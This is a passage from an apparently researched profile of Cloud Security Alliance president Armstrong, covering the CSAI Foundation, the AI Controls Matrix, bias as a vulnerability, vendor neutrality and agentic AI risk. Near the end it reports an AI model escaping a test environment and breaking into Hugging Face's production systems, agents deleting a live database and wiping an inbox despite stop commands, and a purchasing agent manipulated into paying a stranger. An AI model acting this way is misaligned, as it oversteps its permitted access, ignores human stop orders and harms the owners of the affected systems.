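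For now, the case for the programs depends mostly on awards and CSA's own reports. The best public evidence in their favour may be the matrix itself, since anyone can download it and assess its controls, many of which make sense.

### The CSAI Foundation

CSA moved much of this work into a new nonprofit, the CSAI Foundation, launched on 23 March 2026 at the RSA Conference in San Francisco. Its stated mission for the year was "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". This means controlling what AI agents can do on a company's systems: how an agent proves its identity, what it has permission to do, and how anyone can tell whether it is behaving properly. Easterly, who had endorsed the AI Safety Initiative as director of CISA, was now chief executive of the company that runs the conference, and she welcomed the foundation.

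The foundation began with six programs, covering risk monitoring, best practices, education, collaboration among executives, assurance and longer-term projects. In April it gained authority to assign official identification numbers to newly found software vulnerabilities, and it acquired two technical specifications for AI agents.

CSA describes the foundation as both independent and one of its own initiatives. It is a separate legal entity, but Reavis has spoken for it at each major announcement. CSA's *CSAI Foundation* page describes an executive advisory committee with members from AI labs, cloud providers and government.

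The CSAI Foundation's early money came partly from philanthropy. Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with supporting the launch. Coefficient Giving is also a "Vanguard" member, alongside the three security companies in the title. As a philanthropic funder, it has no security products to sell, which makes it a useful counterweight to those companies.

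The vendors' influence is clearest in the projects CSA announced in early August 2026, during a week of security events in Las Vegas. One was an AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which will develop ways to protect, contain and recover data and systems when AI agents cause damage. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026) identifies the center's lead founding partner as Rubrik, which sells software for backing up and recovering data. CSA also released a draft paper on handling the large number of software flaws that AI can now find. It wrote the paper with Qualys, which sells tools for managing such flaws. Both companies have relevant expertise and would benefit if the guidance led customers to buy more of their products. As a sensible precaution, CSA put the Qualys paper out for open peer review.

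The foundation also gained an academic partner, the Nevada Institute of Cybersecurity at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. UNLV's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Frontier AI Leadership* (2026) reports that the RSA Conference's organisers will work with CSA on a summit program about AI and software vulnerabilities.

The most ambitious project is the Catastrophic Risk Annex. Most of the matrix deals with ordinary harms such as leaks, theft and outages. The annex would add controls against catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, and CSA's March announcement also mentioned "existential threats". CSA announced the annex's launch in April and announced it again on 5 August, this time with a three-phase plan (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). CSA will first write the controls. A group of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security will then review and stress-test them, and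 finally auditors will test them on real organisations and AI systems.

The trial audits are the most valuable part of this plan because they could show which controls an outsider can check. An auditor can verify that a lab restricts access to its most capable model or tests it for dangerous abilities before release. Verifying that the tests would have found the danger is much harder, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to compare them against. The audits also require the developers' consent, and the August announcement did not name any developer that had agreed.

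Armstrong has no publicly stated role in the foundation, and neither its page nor its March and August announcements name her. She may well still contribute as president of the organisation that created it, particularly on education.

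## What Armstrong has argued about AI safety, 2025 and 2026

Armstrong has published fairly little on AI safety under her own name. *Safe AI needs all voices* (Armstrong, 2026) is her fullest account of it, a short article for the technology news site SecurityBrief, dated 5 March and timed for International Women's Day. She also spoke to a reporter for CSO Online's *Need help with AI safety?* in 2025 and to Northeastern University for its profile, which appeared on 3 November 2025 according to the Cloud Security Alliance's list of press coverage.

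Neither interviewer pressed Armstrong, so she has not had to answer objections in print, and some of her arguments are only a sentence or two long. CSO had given CSA's AI Safety Initiative an award that year, and Northeastern had built the TAISE course with CSA.

### Biased output as a security weakness

Armstrong wrote that AI systems can pick up the world's inequities because they learn from the world as it is. She mentioned reports of algorithms that "penalize résumé language associated with female candidates" and generative models that fall back on gender stereotypes when they describe leaders. She called these failures "meaningful system vulnerabilities" as well as social harms, because the systems behave in ways that their designers presumably did not intend and their users cannot trust.

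She was probably thinking of Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes how the company trained an experimental model on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the model ignore some of these terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. The company abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

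Nobody attacked Amazon's model. A security engineer could reasonably say that a vulnerability is a weakness someone can exploit, and that a model that rejects good candidates unnoticed is a bad product and a legal liability. By Armstrong's test, almost any serious software bug would count as a vulnerability, which would make the word much less useful for deciding what to fix first.

The official definitions partly support her view. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) counts human error and equipment failure as threat sources alongside hostile attacks, so a vulnerability does not require an attacker. But something still has to trigger the weakness, and a biased hiring model causes harm while running normally. One could call the choice of training data the human error, though that stretches the definition.

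A better defence of Armstrong is that people can exploit this kind of bias. An applicant who learned that the model favoured the word "executed" could repeat it throughout a résumé and outrank better candidates. Someone with access to the training data could also add bias deliberately, and it would look like ordinary bias. In those cases a biased hiring model has a vulnerability in the usual sense, but the bias harms women who apply honestly whether or not anyone exploits it.

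The label matters because it affects who checks the model. Security teams often have testing routines and some power to delay a launch, but their usual checks, such as checksums, would miss this problem. To find it, someone has to change only the gendered words in a résumé and see whether the score changes. Armstrong pointed out that the AI Controls Matrix covers bias monitoring and fairness checks, so CSA does at least ask companies for the right kind of test.

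### Diverse teams and blind spots

Armstrong's remedy is more diverse teams. She wrote that "homogeneous teams share blind spots" and test systems against similar threats. She called diverse teams "demonstrably better" at finding edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system fails, and at building AI that works equally well for different groups. She cited no study, and the evidence is more mixed than "demonstrably" suggests.

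In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data and whether engineers received incentives, reminders about bias or technical advice, then compared 8.2 million predictions with the actual performance of about 20,000 people. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, and the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. This counts against the simplest version of Armstrong's argument, in which a woman on the team notices what the men have missed.

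The same experiment supports a subtler version of the claim. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, which is close to what Armstrong means by shared blind spots, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate. However, the engineers worked alone, and the researchers did the averaging. In a real team, the person who sees the problem has to mention it and the others have to listen, so some of the benefit could easily be lost.

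Studies of ordinary workplace teams give her less support. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined results from 35 articles. Teams that varied more in expertise and other job-related traits performed somewhat better, but variety in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity had no significant relationship with performance. Such research is mostly correlational, so the teams may have performed better because well-run organisations are better at recruiting people with varied skills. The study also predates modern AI, and it measured average performance rather than the ability to catch a rare, dangerous fault.

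Armstrong does not separate the two kinds of diversity. She praises women "with diverse backgrounds and areas of expertise" and recommends collaboration across disciplines. The evidence is stronger for diversity of expertise, and would support adding a recruiter and an employment lawyer to the team building a hiring model, whatever their sex. Armstrong also makes a moral case for treating women fairly, which doesn't depend on this evidence.

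She also argues that visible women in AI safety encourage younger women to enter the field, so that "the pipeline grows". In SC's 2014 issue, Jessica Dillon had criticised this kind of explanation for ignoring discrimination. Armstrong's advice to audit the makeup of AI development teams and sponsor women into AI safety and cloud security jobs partly addresses that criticism. Her other suggestion, recruiting more women into CSA's volunteer working groups, is weaker, since volunteering is easier for people whose employers give them time for it. Although she writes that women's contribution is "worth naming", she does not name any women or give the proportion of CSA's volunteers who are women.

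### Vendor-neutral guidance

Armstrong told Northeastern University that the AI Controls Matrix is unusual because it gives comprehensive guidance on the main risks while staying vendor-neutral. She said many of CSA's experts from large AI and cloud providers think it "valuable and necessary" to make their systems safer "without being tied to a specific product or service". CSO Online lists "Stay vendor neutral" among the initiative's lessons, on the grounds that it builds trust across industries, but the wording is the reporter's.

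A bank that rents servers from Amazon and a hospital that rents them from Microsoft can use the same list of safeguards, and neither has to wonder whether the list is a sales pitch. But the experts Armstrong cites to support her argument work for companies the guidance covers, and some of those companies also help fund CSA's work.

She has been open about these relationships. In ITSPmagazine's *Celebrating 15 Years of Leadership in Cloud Security* (2024), a podcast recorded before CSA's AI summit that May, she called Google "extremely supportive". She had invited Google's Phil Venables to open the event with Kevin Mandia, whose security company Google had bought. According to Vumetric's *Google Cloud/Cloud Security Alliance Report* (2024), CSA had published a survey on AI and security in April that Google Cloud commissioned. Only 12 percent of respondents doubted that AI would improve security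 at their organisation. That result may well be right, but Google Cloud sells AI security tools and stood to benefit from it.

Zscaler is a similar case. In Zscaler's *Cloud Security Alliance President on addressing the cyber skills gap (interview)*, probably from autumn 2023, Armstrong recommended "vendor-neutral training" and credited CSA's founding partners in Zero Trust, "which, of course, includes you". Zscaler has since become a Vanguard member of the CSAI Foundation.

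Armstrong could reply that rivals check each other, since Google is unlikely to accept a control that only Microsoft can meet, and that the people who run large AI systems know best how those systems fail. Customers are also represented on the initiative's leadership council, including the lender Sallie Mae and Procter & Gamble, according to CSO Online.

This reply is convincing where vendors compete, but not where their interests coincide, and model developers would all presumably prefer fewer duties and cheaper audits. "Vendor-neutral" is therefore credible as a claim that CSA has no favourites, but much weaker as a claim that it is independent of the industry. The matrix is mildly reassuring, because it gives model developers duties of their own instead of leaving everything to customers. An outsider can't easily tell which stricter controls the working groups considered and dropped.

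### Free guidance and slow regulation

Armstrong told CSO Online that CSA was "working hard to keep best practices in step with AI's fast pace" and offering free tools that "help bridge industry and government". She also said that adapting quickly was fundamental to the initiative's success. The reporter, rather than Armstrong, drew the contrast with "slower-moving government regulations", but it helps explain her argument. If the technology changes faster than the law, guidance that anyone can use and CSA can revise may fill part of the gap.

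In April 2026, CSA helped produce a briefing, with more than 60 contributors, on software flaws discovered by AI. Over 250 CISOs reviewed it in a single weekend, according to CSA's *Press Releases*. The matrix changes more slowly, which is probably sensible, since companies need time to put controls in place and auditors need a stable text.

Speed does not help CSA enforce its guidance. CSA cannot fine companies that ignore it, demand their internal records or order dangerous products off the market. The most careless companies are the least likely to download the matrix. The matrix also gives no right of appeal to a woman rejected by a biased hiring model.

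Voluntary rules can gain some force if a bank requires a STAR listing in its contracts or a regulator adopts CSA's controls. This works when the customer wants the protection, but an employer who is content with a biased hiring model won't insist on a fairness test.

CSA partly conceded the point in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which says the CSAI Foundation was created because "guidance alone is not enough for the agentic era". It proposes that the foundation operate "the systems that enable trust", which still leaves participation largely up to companies.

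### AI agents inside business processes

In her March 2026 article, Armstrong warned that AI agents were beginning to act autonomously within business processes. She thought this would make companies more productive but would also bring risk "at levels we've not seen before". She gave no example, but *The hidden risk of AI autonomy* (Reavis, 2026) describes an AI purchasing agent that approves a large payment to a stranger because an attacker "knew how to ask".

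Four months after Armstrong's article, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). CSA held a call about the incident with some 700 CISOs, as The Stack's *Runtime* reported, and published its guidance before the end of the month.

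The incident supports Armstrong's general warning, since agents caused serious harm without a human attacker. But it doesn't fit the details well, because it began in an AI developer's security test and she was writing about agents doing ordinary company work. The Cybersecurity Awesomeness Podcast (2026) describes two smaller failures that fit better. One agent deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, and another wiped a Meta executive's inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

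Such failures may be common. In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 65 percent of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. That figure gives little indication of severity, because an "incident" could be anything from a misdirected email to a lost database.

In 2024, Armstrong told ITSPmagazine that AI "executes faster than human beings can think", according to a machine-made transcript, so people would always have to supply creativity and critical thinking. She has not resolved the difficulty that if an agent can delete a database in seconds, even a thoughtful person who reviews its work afterwards is too late. People have to use their judgement earlier, when they decide what the agent may access and which actions need approval.

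### Catastrophic risk and binding law

Armstrong does not appear to have said publicly whether people could lose control of advanced AI, whether it could cause human extinction, or whether she supports a pause in development or binding safety laws. CSO Online mentions artificial superintelligence, but in the reporter's words. The bleakest scenario she discussed with ITSPmagazine was a government exercise on cascading cloud failures, which she compared to Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. (She added that it was fun to take part in.)

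CSA has gone further as an organisation. It is developing the Catastrophic Risk Annex, and its 2026 blog post *Downwind AI Escapes* treats escapes by AI models as industrial accidents and explores a possible path to regulation. Armstrong may agree with all of this, but Reavis has been the one to speak for the annex. Armstrong wrote bluntly about prosecutors and the NSA when she was an editor, but as president she represents members who probably disagree about AI regulation, which would be reason enough to keep her own opinion private.
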